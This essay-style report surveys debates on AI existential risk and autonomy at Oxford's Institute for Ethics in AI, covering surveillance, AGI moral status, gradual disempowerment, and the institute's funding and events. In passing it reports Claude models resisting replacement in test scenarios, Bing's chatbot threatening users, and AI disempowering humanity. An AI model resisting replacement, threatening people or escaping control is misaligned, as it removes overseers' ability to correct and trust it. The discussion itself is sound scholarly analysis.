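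A government could use AI to watch its citizens permanently. It might begin by installing face recognition after a terrorist attack, and later connect the cameras to phone records and bank payments. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or roughly one person in 60. Such a system needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse or change sides. AI could read messages and track faces with far fewer people. If it identified the organisers of every protest before they could meet, citizens might never again be able to remove their government.

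| Case | AI it requires | How long the effects last | How well people understand it | How extreme it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program wrongly rejects a tenant | Existing | Months or years | Well | Severe for each household |
| AI-run surveillance becomes permanent | Existing or somewhat better | Generations | Partly: the tools exist, but permanence is uncertain | Could be existential without killing everyone |
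| A superintelligence kills everyone | Much more advanced | For ever | Poorly, and experts disagree | Extinction |

Permanent surveillance requires only near-term technology but would have long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such cases, and asked how existing systems might permanently change norms of privacy or make inequality irreversible. Permanent surveillance also overlaps with Tasioulas's main concern. He told Karagiannis that the greatest danger was AI that served large companies or authoritarian governments because democracies had failed to direct it. If that failure became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense.

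Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one that builds up through smaller, connected disruptions until society can no longer recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present harms could also worsen other existential risks. Loi and colleagues suggest one way this might happen: human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against threats to everybody's survival.

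This route to disaster is also speculative because, like Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, it depends on several uncertain steps in a row. Tasioulas and Ober criticise forecasts of extinction as contestable, and critics who warn of a permanent loss of democracy should expect the same objection. These critics do have one advantage, because limits on surveillance are worthwhile even if the worst never happens. A law that required police to delete face recognition data after 30 days, and forbade arrests based only on a computer's match, would protect innocent suspects now and make a permanent surveillance system harder to build.

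Protecting people from one of these dangers could still increase the other. Brauner and Chan also suggested in TIME that governments monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, and for what. This is a modest intrusion if dangerous AI can run only in a few hundred data centres. But if it could run on a laptop, a government determined to prevent extinction might want to inspect everyone's laptop, and citizens would have to decide how much surveillance to accept for protection from AI.

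## AI as a tool, the moral status of machines and the loss of human autonomy

Even without government surveillance, people could lose control of their lives by handing over work and decisions to machines that do them faster. Ober and Tasioulas want companies to prevent this by building AI systems as "intelligent tools", which help people use their own abilities instead of making those abilities unnecessary. They borrow the phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted tools and not colleagues, and add that AI systems should not be our friends, lovers or fellow citizens either. They think nobody should try to build AGI, the technology industry's usual goal.

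### Tools at work

Ober and Tasioulas are happy for machines to take over dangerous or demeaning jobs. They worry about machines taking over other jobs, because work gives people more than wages. A nurse or a plumber achieves something difficult and worthwhile, cooperates with colleagues and customers, and gains the self-respect that lets citizens treat one another as equals. They add, following the philosopher David Wiggins, that people come to understand the world by working on things that resist them, as a carpenter learns about wood.

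Ober and Tasioulas doubt that leisure could replace what people get from work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes looked forward to a time when people would hardly need to work and could learn to enjoy themselves. Ober and Tasioulas think he gave passive enjoyment too much weight. Other writers have suggested that people could find achievement in games, perhaps in virtual reality. Ober and Tasioulas reply that the goals of most games, such as putting a ball in a hole, are trivial, so skill at golf could not give most people what they get from nursing or farming. This argument is persuasive about nursing but less so about the pointless office jobs they also mention, which many people would gladly exchange for more time with a local football team.

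Estimates of how many jobs are at risk vary widely. Ober and Tasioulas cite a 2017 Oxford study that put the figure at 47 per cent for the United States, but they are wary of it because it counted school bus drivers among those whom computers could replace, and few parents would put twenty children on a bus with no adult on board. They also cite a 2018 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that machines could take over fewer than 5 per cent of occupations completely, but about 30 per cent of the tasks in 60 per cent of occupations.

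According to McKinsey's figures, AI would change most jobs and eliminate few. But whether a tool helps workers or replaces them depends on demand for their work as well as the tool's design. Suppose an agency employs ten translators and buys software that doubles their output. The agency still needs all ten if orders double, but only five if orders stay the same.

Ober and Tasioulas therefore want workers to have a say in how their employers use AI, and point to Germany, where employees are represented on companies' supervisory boards. The translators might vote to keep everyone on and work shorter weeks. But if a rival agency dismissed half its staff and charged less, they could not make customers pay their higher price.

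### Agents that work unsupervised

In June 2024, when Ober and Tasioulas published their paper, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered one question at a time. Even then, they wrote that AI systems could operate without human guidance beyond a certain point, with results that their designers did not fully control or predict. Agents take this much further, because they can work on a task for hours, use other software and report back when they have finished.

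In Ober and Tasioulas's account, people use a tool only after they have decided what to achieve and which means are morally acceptable. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter has already made these decisions, but a manager who tells an agent to cut her firm's supply costs by 10 per cent overnight has not. The agent may have to choose between dropping a small supplier that depends on the firm and buying from a factory with a poor safety record. Ober and Tasioulas want people to make this kind of judgement, but the manager may not learn of the choice until the next morning.

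"Intelligent tool" is therefore a poor description of such an agent, but it is still a useful standard for designing one. The manager could forbid the agent to end contracts, limit its spending and require it to ask before doing anything hard to undo. The agent could then compare prices overnight and leave the decision to her. She would lose some time, and if the agent kept making good suggestions, she would be increasingly tempted to remove the restrictions.

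If she did remove them, it would be hard to say who was responsible for the small supplier's ruin, because she did not choose it and the agent cannot answer for it as an employee could. David Storrs-Fox, a research fellow at the Institute for Ethics in AI, works on this kind of problem by studying what groups made up of people and AI agents can do and what moral responsibility they might bear.

### Aristotle's natural slaves

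Aristotle imagined intelligent tools in the *Politics*. He wrote that if shuttles could weave and plectrums play lyres on their own, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters no slaves. Since no such devices existed, he argued that some human beings were natural slaves, or living tools. He thought such people could follow reasoning and carry out complicated instructions, but could not work out for themselves what was worth doing, and so needed a master to direct them.

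Ober and Tasioulas think Aristotle's own evidence undermines his theory of natural slavery. He admitted that nobody could tell a natural slave from anyone else by looking, and the slaves around him spoke, reasoned, and felt pleasure and pain. They think he held on to the theory because he could not see how a good community would get its work done without slaves. This is a warning about motives, because a company that earns billions from a machine's labour has a strong incentive to conclude that the machine does not matter morally.

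Because of this lesson, they object to treating AGI as a tool to control. They think that if an AGI had moral status, and perhaps even rights, it would be "deeply morally ill-judged" to see it as an instrument to align with human purposes, as if the aim were to create a new race of slaves.

The weakest part of this argument is the premise that an AGI would very probably have moral status. Many philosophers believe we can wrong a being only if it has experiences, and a machine might solve every problem a human can without feeling anything. Others think the ability to reason about what to do is enough. Ober and Tasioulas seem closer to the second group. They hold that rational capacities, more than consciousness, set human beings apart, though they allow that such capacities may require consciousness.

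They also concede that nobody knows what would be good for a being without a human nature. People might therefore be sure that an AGI mattered but not know how to treat it well, including, for example, whether switching it off for a week would harm it.

### May people control a machine that matters?

If a dangerous AGI had no moral status, controlling it would wrong no one. If it had the same status as a person, people could still protect themselves from it, as they can from one another. For example, a health authority may quarantine a blameless traveller who has a deadly infection, provided that the danger is serious and no milder measure would work. Either way, people may contain the machine, so Ober and Tasioulas go too far in objecting to the very idea of control. The control problem would still exist, and trying to solve it would be reasonable.

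Moral status would, however, limit what else people could do to an AGI. An authority that confines an infected traveller must give her decent conditions and release her when the danger has passed, and it may not make her work for nothing. A company would probably want both to contain an AGI and to sell its labour, but self-defence justifies only the containment. The company would also have less of an excuse than a city that an infected traveller happens to visit, because it would have created the danger itself in the hope of profit.

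Alignment is harder to defend than containment. A fully aligned machine would want to serve people and would have no wish to escape. Aristotle similarly claimed that the interests of those he called natural slaves coincided with their masters'. Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* features an animal bred to want to be eaten, and its enthusiasm makes the arrangement seem worse. The philosopher Adam Bales, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing machines with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. One objection is that nobody chooses their first desires, and parents also try to raise children who will want to help others. But good parents expect their children to question those desires and eventually to leave home.

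Research on AI welfare has begun to address its conflict with AI safety. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that safety researchers confine, monitor, deceive and alter AI systems, which would raise serious ethical questions if they did it to people. They conclude that the tension is moderately strong and recommend looking for measures that serve both safety and welfare. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad were more pessimistic in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute. They argue that if companies create systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them misaligned.

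Some measures seem to serve both AI welfare and safety. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, the learned numbers that determine how each model behaves, for at least as long as the company exists. This is a precaution in case the models matter morally. It may also make them safer, because Claude models had resisted replacement in some fictional test scenarios, and the promise gives them less reason to do so.

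In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that the systems would have more to gain from trade than from conflict. But machines with property could also outbid people for land and energy.

Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, have moral status, so engineers have to act on probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has moral status can easily justify storing its weights, which costs little, but not leaving it running while it attacks a hospital's computers.

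Ober and Tasioulas would avoid the conflict by not creating AGI, and they say it would be immoral to use AGI as a tool if people did create it. Their position is more restrictive than most proposals for AI safety, and it does not depend on any forecast of extinction. It leaves open what to do about a dangerous AGI that already exists.

### Two meanings of "existential"

*AI Ethics with Aristotle* begins with a video of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Technologists show him a computer-generated human figure writhing across a floor, and say they want to build a machine that draws as people do. He tells them it is "an insult to life itself". Ober and Tasioulas think his reaction points to the most fundamental "existential" challenge of AI. People have long thought that their intelligence gives them a special value, and they may struggle to live meaningful lives if machines can match it.

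Using the word this way has some merit, since it already covers some catastrophes that everybody survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a prosperous humanity that has permanently lost influence over the direction of civilisation. Explaining why this would be so bad requires some account of what makes life worth living, and Ober and Tasioulas have one in their Aristotelian view of flourishing.

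But using one word for both dangers makes it easy to confuse them. An illustrator who loses heart because a program draws better than she does is having an existential crisis in the everyday sense. She may recover, or find that people still want her drawings, whereas humanity cannot recover from extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* avoids the confusion by assessing people's current influence separately from the chance that they will lose it for good. A country under military occupation, for example, might have little influence over its own affairs this year but good prospects of regaining it.

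Ober and Tasioulas do not show that the loss of meaning would be permanent, and only people who are still alive could suffer from it. Chess is still extremely popular even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, which is some evidence that people can live with superior machines. Ober and Tasioulas could fairly reply that they never expected most people to find fulfilment in chess.

### "Autocomplete for life"

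Philipp Koralus, who directs the institute's Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab), is concerned with how people might give up their independence one decision at a time. In a January 2026 lecture published by the institute, he distinguished agency, which is being able to pursue one's ends effectively, from autonomy, which is judging for oneself. He thinks people risk losing one or the other, because those who avoid AI may fall behind those who use it, while those who rely on it may stop making their own judgements.

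The second danger is greatest where AI is most useful. Koralus said that people become more productive the higher up in their chain of judgement they bring in AI. A student who writes her own job applications and uses AI only to correct the spelling saves a few minutes. If AI also writes the applications and chooses the jobs, she saves days, and if it tells her what career to want, she never has to work that out herself. At some point, she has turned on a kind of what Koralus called "autocomplete for life". She might be very successful, and so still have agency, but it would no longer be clear whose goals she was achieving.

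Koralus sees this happening on a small scale in social media. By some estimates, he said, recommendation systems steer about 14 billion hours of human attention a day, or nearly two hours for every person alive. People rarely set out to spend half an hour watching cat videos, but they keep going after a couple of good ones.

An AI system that only gives advice can also gain this kind of influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that such a system becomes an actor as its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose an investor checks nine out of ten of a system's tips in the first month and one out of ten a year later. If checking always reveals a bad tip, the chance that she acts on a bad tip has risen from 10 to 90 per cent, although the system is no worse than before. A company whose pre-launch tests covered only whether single answers were harmful would have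 missed this increase.

### Replacing nudges with questions

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) rejects one apparent solution, which is to have AI steer people gently towards whatever is good for them. Governments and employers already use such "nudges", for example by enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because somebody always has to present a choice in some way. Koralus answers that an arrangement designed for a purpose differs from one that grew up gradually, as many old cities did without a planner.

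Koralus thinks AI would make nudges much more dangerous. People can argue about whether sugary drinks should carry a warning because everyone sees the same one. If an assistant steers each person differently, nobody knows what other people have seen, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. A central system would also apply one model of the world to millions of decisions. Koralus values science and markets because they let many people try different things and learn from the results. Employees who have never had to think about their pensions may be slow to react when the default plan stops suiting them.

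Koralus models his alternative on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions about a subject but does not try to persuade her of a particular answer. He calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it no matter which relevant questions she went on to consider.

For example, someone in a hurry might order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, which is what he would choose after long reflection. If the delivery app shows him a large sign about the most popular dishes, he may instead order one of those for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he thought about it. The sign makes his choice less his own, even though it removes none of his options and may be accurate.

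People can also use questions to manipulate others. In his lecture, Koralus said that a philosopher differs from a sophist in seeking the truth, not in asking a particular sequence of questions. He concluded that AI systems may need significant autonomy to protect human autonomy.

An independent AI system conflicts with the idea of AI as a tool. It also brings back the control problem, because people would need to know what the system was really aiming at. Koralus could reply that the system needs independence only in what it asks and argues, and doesn't need any power to act. That would help, but a trusted adviser can do harm through advice alone.

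Koralus also wants people to own their AI systems, keep their conversations private and choose among competing products. Ownership and privacy would make it harder for companies or governments to influence users. Competition might help less, because a tired person may prefer an assistant that agrees with her. Koralus asks who would buy an agent that confronted them with unpleasant health warnings. That doubt could also apply to an agent that keeps checking whether users have thought things through.

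### The HAI Lab's projects

Koralus founded the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab) in 2024 to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. The Cosmos Institute supports the lab, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*. The HAI Lab website traces this kind of work back to Bertrand Russell, whose research on mathematical knowledge eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer. The website describes AI as a toolbox for enhancing human intelligence instead of replacing it, which is close to Ober and Tasioulas's view. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* says such work needs "philosopher-builders", who have exceptional technical skills and can think systematically about values.

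Inquiry Chat is HAI Lab's most direct attempt to build what Koralus proposed, and the lab's *The Inquiry Complex* presents it as a first proof of concept. The program takes a user through a network of linked questions, by text or voice, and tracks how well her view holds up. The first two sets of questions come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A user who wanted to ban offensive opinions might have to explain why she would trust a government to identify them.

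HAI Lab's *Writing Anima* describes another program, which comments on a draft from the standpoint of texts the user chooses, such as a reading list or her own research notes. The program can run entirely on a sufficiently powerful personal computer, which fits Koralus's demand for privacy. One risk is that a student might mistake a simulated Mill for the real one and stop reading him.

Two other projects are about reasoning. PyETR is a software model of Koralus's theory that human reason seeks erotetic equilibrium, and Humans In Humans Out tests whether language models reason as people do, including when people make mistakes. Peter Danenberg, an engineer at Google DeepMind, is working with Koralus and Edward Harcourt on a system to supplement Oxford tutorials. They want to learn whether language models can ask questions that help people reason through their own positions.

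A trial could test these ideas by giving some students Inquiry Chat and others an ordinary chatbot, then comparing how well the two groups could defend their views against new objections a month later. It would not show whether people would choose Inquiry Chat over a program that offered to decide for them.

Some of the lab's members work on problems closer to AI safety. Zhonghao He and Tianyi Qiu study how to align AI with human preferences when AI is changing those preferences, a problem Stuart Russell left open.

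### Gradual disempowerment

Whole societies might lose their independence in much the same way as Koralus's users. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which companies, governments and individuals keep replacing people with AI because it is cheaper or better. People become less and less necessary until they can no longer influence the institutions they depend on, even if no machine rebels or misunderstands its instructions.

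Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relied on AI to one that lives on oil revenue, whose rulers can often ignore their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them. A government that gets 80 per cent of its money from AI companies may be able to wait out a general strike that would be an emergency for a government that gets 80 per cent from taxes on wages.

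A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the government for their living, and it would have more power over them. Tasioulas doubts that such an income could make up for the loss of work. Together, these objections make the policy look much less like a complete solution.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than now but control a shrinking share of the economy, and vote for politicians who rely on AI to draft and interpret laws. In the absolute case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford basic necessities, which could end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible, which would make even the relative case an existential catastrophe.

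*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a related distinction by Bales between AI systems dominating people, undermining people's power to get what they want, and playing the main part in determining humanity's future. Relative disempowerment could lead to the last of these without any system dominating anyone.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this with how individuals use chatbots. It argues that people working alone will probably have to compete with people who use AI assistants before AI agents compete with people directly. If those who let their assistants make the value judgements also get more done, a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody chose. A student on autocomplete harms mainly herself, but a whole profession working that way could change what newspapers print or how courts reason.

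Much of this is close to what the institute's members already worry about. Their doubts about paper-clip machines hardly affect the scenario, since every AI system in it could be perfectly obedient. Their doubts about forecasts matter more, because the scenario assumes AI will be able to replace most human labour and thought.

The main disagreement is about competition. Ober and Tasioulas hope that workers and citizens will choose to use AI as a tool, but an agency that keeps all ten of its translators may lose customers to one that keeps five. A tool-based economy would therefore need rules that bind all competitors, and in some industries those rules would have to be international. Koralus relies on decentralised markets to protect people from central control. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, a decentralised market could itself push people out, because each firm can replace its staff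 without a central planner.

Humanistic ethics also corrects a weakness in Kulveit and colleagues' account. They call an institution aligned if it gives people what they want, but they acknowledge that culture shapes what people want. Institutions could therefore count as aligned if people had learned from entertainment and news to be content without any influence. Ober and Tasioulas could say that these people had still lost something, as they could about a generation that no longer minds robot judges.

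In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios neglect conflict and people's ability to organise resistance, and that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Ober and Tasioulas would probably agree, since they too reject technological determinism.

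Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that states could use AI to anticipate protests. This shows only how resistance might fail, so Jedlička is right that the outcome is more open than they suggest, though their argument also implies that the timing of resistance matters. Strikes work because someone needs the strikers' labour, so people who want to keep their influence have more bargaining power now than they would after machines had taken over most of their work.

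## Whom the institute appoints, invites and funds

The arguments described so far are those of individuals, but the institute itself decides whom to employ, invite and pay. These decisions involve trade-offs, since a doctoral place given to a student of privacy can't also go to a student of power-seeking AI.

An institute's appointments, invitations and funding can show that it engages with existential-risk thinking, absorbs it or resists it. It engages by giving the arguments a proper hearing, and invitations to people on both sides would be evidence of that. It absorbs the thinking by making preventing an AI catastrophe part of its own work, which would show up in long-term posts, scholarships and research themes. It resists by arguing that existential risk deserves less attention, or by setting rules that keep the subject out.

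### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme

Most of the institute's well-known outsiders come through the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which Caroline Green, the director of research, leads. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025) announced it on 3 March 2025 as a five-year initiative. The Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation supports it, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Revolutionising AI Ethics*. That page gives bias, privacy, accountability and transparency as examples of the problems the programme is meant to tackle. It is unclear whether the foundation's money is part of Schwarzman's original £150 million.

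The first four fellows fitted that description. Joy Buolamwini was to work on bias, Yuval Shany on digital human rights, Alondra Nelson on putting ethical frameworks into practice, and Cass Sunstein on AI's predictions and people's aversion to relying on them. None had a project on loss of control over AI.

Later fellows have had to apply, and the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Join us* sets out the terms for 2026/27. Fellows receive £2,000 a month for six or 12 months, plus flights and visa costs, and can ask for help funding a workshop or exhibition. They have no supervisor, and may work remotely and keep their existing jobs. The programme wanted three or four people, so stipends would total at most £96,000. It received so many applications that it closed the competition three days early, on 12 June 2026.

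The call excludes early-stage proposals and projects devoted only to "blue-skies research". Applicants must already have a project under way, with partners and a plan for measuring its effects. A mathematician hoping to extend Tarsney's theorems about power would therefore have little chance, while an engineer already testing a shutdown system with a hospital might have a good one. Since much alignment research is at an early stage, the rule probably excludes more of it than of work on, say, copyright. But it would also exclude a speculative project on the rights of robots, so it looks more like a preference for quick practical results than resistance to alignment research.

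An earlier call allowed a narrower range of topics. Opportunities for Africans, a website that lists scholarships and fellowships, reposted it with a deadline of January 2026. Applicants had to choose among law and policy, creativity, care and health, and "AI and Humanity". A lawyer drafting an international agreement on dangerous models could have applied under law and policy, but no topic obviously covered technical work on safety. In the June call, the institute instead asked for a match with at least one of its research priorities.

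The Accelerator Fellowship Programme's activities follow the same pattern. Its *All Pages* lists consultations on an international AI bill of human rights in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard, Pretoria and London; a world tour of *Coded Bias*, the documentary about Buolamwini's research; and a collaboration with the BBC on young people's trust in AI. Other titles concern copyright and social care.

"Alignment" also appears in these titles, but in a broader sense than is usual in AI safety. One project on "civic AI" aims to reimagine alignment for "relational health", and a session at a London festival was about reimagining it "for humans". Both apply the term to how technology affects relationships and communities. This use is legitimate, since alignment can include what people ought to want, but counting every mention as work on the control problem would greatly overestimate how much of that work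 the programme supports.

### Visitors, doctoral students and staff

David Thorstad came to the institute as a visiting fellow in the summer term of 2026. For the following academic year, the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Visiting Fellowship in Ethics of AI (2026/27)* (2025) offers up to nine weeks' free accommodation, a return flight, a networking allowance and a desk, but no stipend. Visitors must live in Oxford during the term, present their research and take part in seminars. The institute prefers candidates who would find it hard to come without its help. Thorstad's predecessor in autumn 2025 was Alysia Blackham, a Melbourne law professor who spoke about using AI to advance equality at work.

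A doctoral scholarship is a larger commitment for the Institute for Ethics in AI than hosting an unpaid visitor for a term. In August 2026 the institute listed eight graduate scholars. Helena Ward studies intimacy and privacy, Luka Veljovic studies fully automated construction contracts, and Zandi Eberstadt wants to design systems that measurably improve people's well-being in different cultures. Elise Racine, who works on population health, holds a scholarship named after both the institute and the investment firm Baillie Gifford. None of the eight profiles mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

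Some of this work could still be useful for safety. Varad Vishwarupe studies explainable AI, the attempt to show why a system produced a particular result. A method for finding out why a program flagged a healthy patient might also help explain why an agent disabled a safeguard. Thomas Mitchell, a postdoctoral fellow who previously studied technologically enhanced ways of influencing people, works on trustworthy AI. His work could also be useful, because safety engineers and people deciding whether to trust an AI agent both need to know what it will do when nobody is checking.

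Carina Prunkl has expertise in AI safety, but safety is not her main job at the Institute for Ethics in AI. She worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so she knows the literature on extreme risks well. At the Oxford institute, she is working with Jun Zhao and Leslye Dias Duran on children's agency in an age of AI, and her seminar there in May 2026 was about AI as bureaucratic decision-making.

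The institute once had a more technical post. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists Vincent Conitzer in a profile as *Head of Technical AI Engagement at the Institute for Ethics in AI*. Conitzer is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies cooperation among AI systems. By August 2026 the institute's team page listed neither him nor that title. The closest remaining role is head of human-centred AI, held by Nigel Shadbolt.

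The institute also offers executive education in "ethical AI leadership", which is likely to be more useful to managers buying hiring software than to researchers working on how to contain a superintelligence.

### The Cosmos Institute's money and its founder's views

Donors can influence an institute without dictating conclusions, by paying for one line of research to grow faster than the others. The clearest case here is the HAI Lab. Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) reported that the Cosmos Institute funds the lab. Brendan McCord, who founded Cosmos, sold two AI companies for $400 million. Cosmos also helped endow the professorship of philosophy and AI that Philipp Koralus holds, which is named after McCord. It isn't clear how much Cosmos has given in total.

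McCord has written about AI risk. In the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, he proposes a "third way" between those who expect technology to end in disaster and those who want it to advance as fast as possible. He calls for optimism with a clear idea of what technology is good for and an awareness of its dangers.

McCord went into more detail in *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025), a podcast he recorded with Green for the Accelerator programme. They discussed a call for "red lines" on AI that Yoshua Bengio and others had just signed. McCord thought the signatories were clearly worried about existential risk. He did not say they were wrong, and he accepted that such high stakes deserve careful thought, but he objected that both the pessimists and their opponents had a reductive idea of what it means to be human. He wanted more attention for autonomy,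 which he called one of the big concerns about AI, and he complained that existential risk had "really, really significant philanthropic backing" while human flourishing had far too little.

He is right that work on existential risk has rich supporters, as Open Philanthropy's $336 million for alignment research shows. Whether flourishing has too little support depends on what it includes. Philanthropists already spend enormous sums on it if education, health care and the arts count, but few large donors fund software that helps people reason for themselves. McCord has become one of them.

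McCord also says that some serious philosophers, "especially effective altruists", would let AI do people's moral reasoning because human judgement is so biased. Effective altruists look for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and many of them worry about existential risk. McCord names nobody, and his description does not fit everyone with that worry. Stuart Russell, for example, wants machines to let their owners switch them off, and he fears that they might mould people's preferences. He and McCord could support some of the same designs, such as an assistant that asked before acting and did not try to make its user dependent.

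People who worry about different AI risks might differ over decentralisation. The University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* gives reason, decentralisation and human autonomy as examples of ideas that the HAI Lab will build into AI. Suppose 10,000 towns each run a powerful model on their own computers. No company could use all of the models to manipulate the country, and one town's mistake need not affect the others. But if the models shared a dangerous flaw, nobody could switch them all off at once. Someone mainly worried about tyranny has reason to welcome this arrangement, while someone mainly worried about escaped AI has reason to want a central register and a way to shut the models down.

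There is no sign that McCord told Koralus what to think. Koralus published *Reason and Inquiry*, the book behind his theory of questions, in 2023, the year before the lab opened, so McCord more likely found a philosopher whose ideas he already liked. The effect on the institute may be similar either way, because it now has an endowed chair and a laboratory for one approach to AI and nothing comparable for the control problem.

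Cosmos money has also brought the AI industry's concerns to Oxford. McCord says that the HAI Lab lets researchers from leading companies pursue questions that would make no commercial sense, such as how a machine could help people become more virtuous. On 20 May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the annual lecture that the lab runs with Cosmos, titled "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not". HAI Lab (2026) counted more than 400 people there. The lecture was about how increasingly powerful AI might transform society, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic publishes reports on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe, so by inviting Clark the hosts engaged with people who take that possibility seriously, though the lecture's title suited the hosts.

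### Eighty-four events

The Future of Humanity Institute took part in Oxford's discussions of AI ethics from early on. *AI Governance and Ethics* (Dafoe and Prunkl, 2020) was a talk given on 27 January 2020 in a seminar series that Oxford held while setting up the new institute. Both speakers worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at the time, and Allan Dafoe ran its centre on AI governance.

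The two projects seemed close at the time, judging by the University of Oxford's transcript. Dafoe said he had come to understand "ethics in AI" as covering every important effect of the technology, including unemployment, damage to democracy and a higher risk of nuclear war, so he thought his centre and the ethicists were studying the same problems with somewhat different tools. He said that governments had once discussed giving the League of Nations control of all bomber aircraft, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had spent months discussing UN control of nuclear materials. He also said that the conversation had perhaps neglected AI safety. Prunkl followed with a talk on whether AI might undermine people's ability to act on beliefs and values that are genuinely their own.

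Prunkl's subject has since become central to the HAI Lab. Dafoe's remark about safety had less effect, judging by the events the Faculty of Philosophy lists for the Institute for Ethics in AI. The list begins in October 2020 and has 84 entries up to June 2026. The entries omit the year, but the order of the terms makes it clear.

The table's narrow count includes only talks about losing control of AI or about AI that seeks power. The wide count adds any other talk with "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

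| Year | Events listed | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 19 | 0 | 2 |
| 2025 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 2026 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 84 | 3 | 7 |

The three talks in the narrow count are Russell's "Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" in February 2025, Mitchell's "Trustworthy AI and the King Midas problem" on 2 June 2026, and Thorstad's "Instrumental convergence and power-seeking" two weeks later. Russell's and Mitchell's titles do not mention control, but Russell uses "provably beneficial" to describe machines that would remain under control, and he usually illustrates what happens when they don't with the Midas legend. In the other four talks, Alondra Nelson discussed "thick alignment" (2023), Ray Eitel-Porter discussed whose problem AI safety is (2024), Sylvie Delacroix discussed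 "value-alignment" (2024), and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind discussed alignment as the fair treatment of claims (2025).

By comparison, 17 of the 84 event titles mention law, rights, democracy or elections, and six mention work or workers. Talks about control make up less than 4 per cent of the events, or 8 per cent on the wide count. An institute that had absorbed existential-risk thinking would presumably hold more such talks. If the subject were one of six equal priorities, about 14 events would have covered it.

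However, titles are a crude measure. Ruth Chang's "Two Mistakes in AI Design?" is in neither count, although Chang presented parity as a solution to misalignment. Christopher Summerfield spoke in March 2026 about AI and human agency, and the list gives his affiliation as the AI Safety Institute, a British government body. Seth Lazar spoke in February 2023 about Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, soon after it had threatened some users. Adding these three talks would bring the wide count to ten, or 12 per cent. At least five other entries give no subject.

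The list is also incomplete. It has no entries for summer 2025 or autumn 2026, and it omits Clark's lecture and the summit on AI and human rights in October 2026.

All three talks about control came in 2025 and 2026, so the institute had begun to discuss the control problem in its own seminars by 2025 and continued to do so in 2026. The timing also suggests growing interest. If three talks fell at random among the 84, the chance that all of them would be among the last 28 is only about 3 per cent. But this figure overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results and two of the talks came in a single term.

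### "Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?"

The most obvious omission from the faculty's list is a public event at which the institute's director discussed extinction. The University of Oxford's *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped* (2023) advertised a panel at Jesus College on 21 November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, on whether robots would take people's jobs and whether humanity would "lose control to some form of superintelligence".

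Nigel Shadbolt introduced the panel, and Alex Connock of Oxford's business school chaired it. According to a University of Oxford announcement, the panellists were John Tasioulas, Caroline Green, Helen Margetts, who studies government and the internet, and the engineer Jakob Foerster. Foerster studies how AI systems learn to interact with one another, and he spoke about this at an institute seminar the following February. Nobody on the panel came from the Future of Humanity Institute or the Global Priorities Institute, although both were still open and the first was in the same faculty as Tasioulas.

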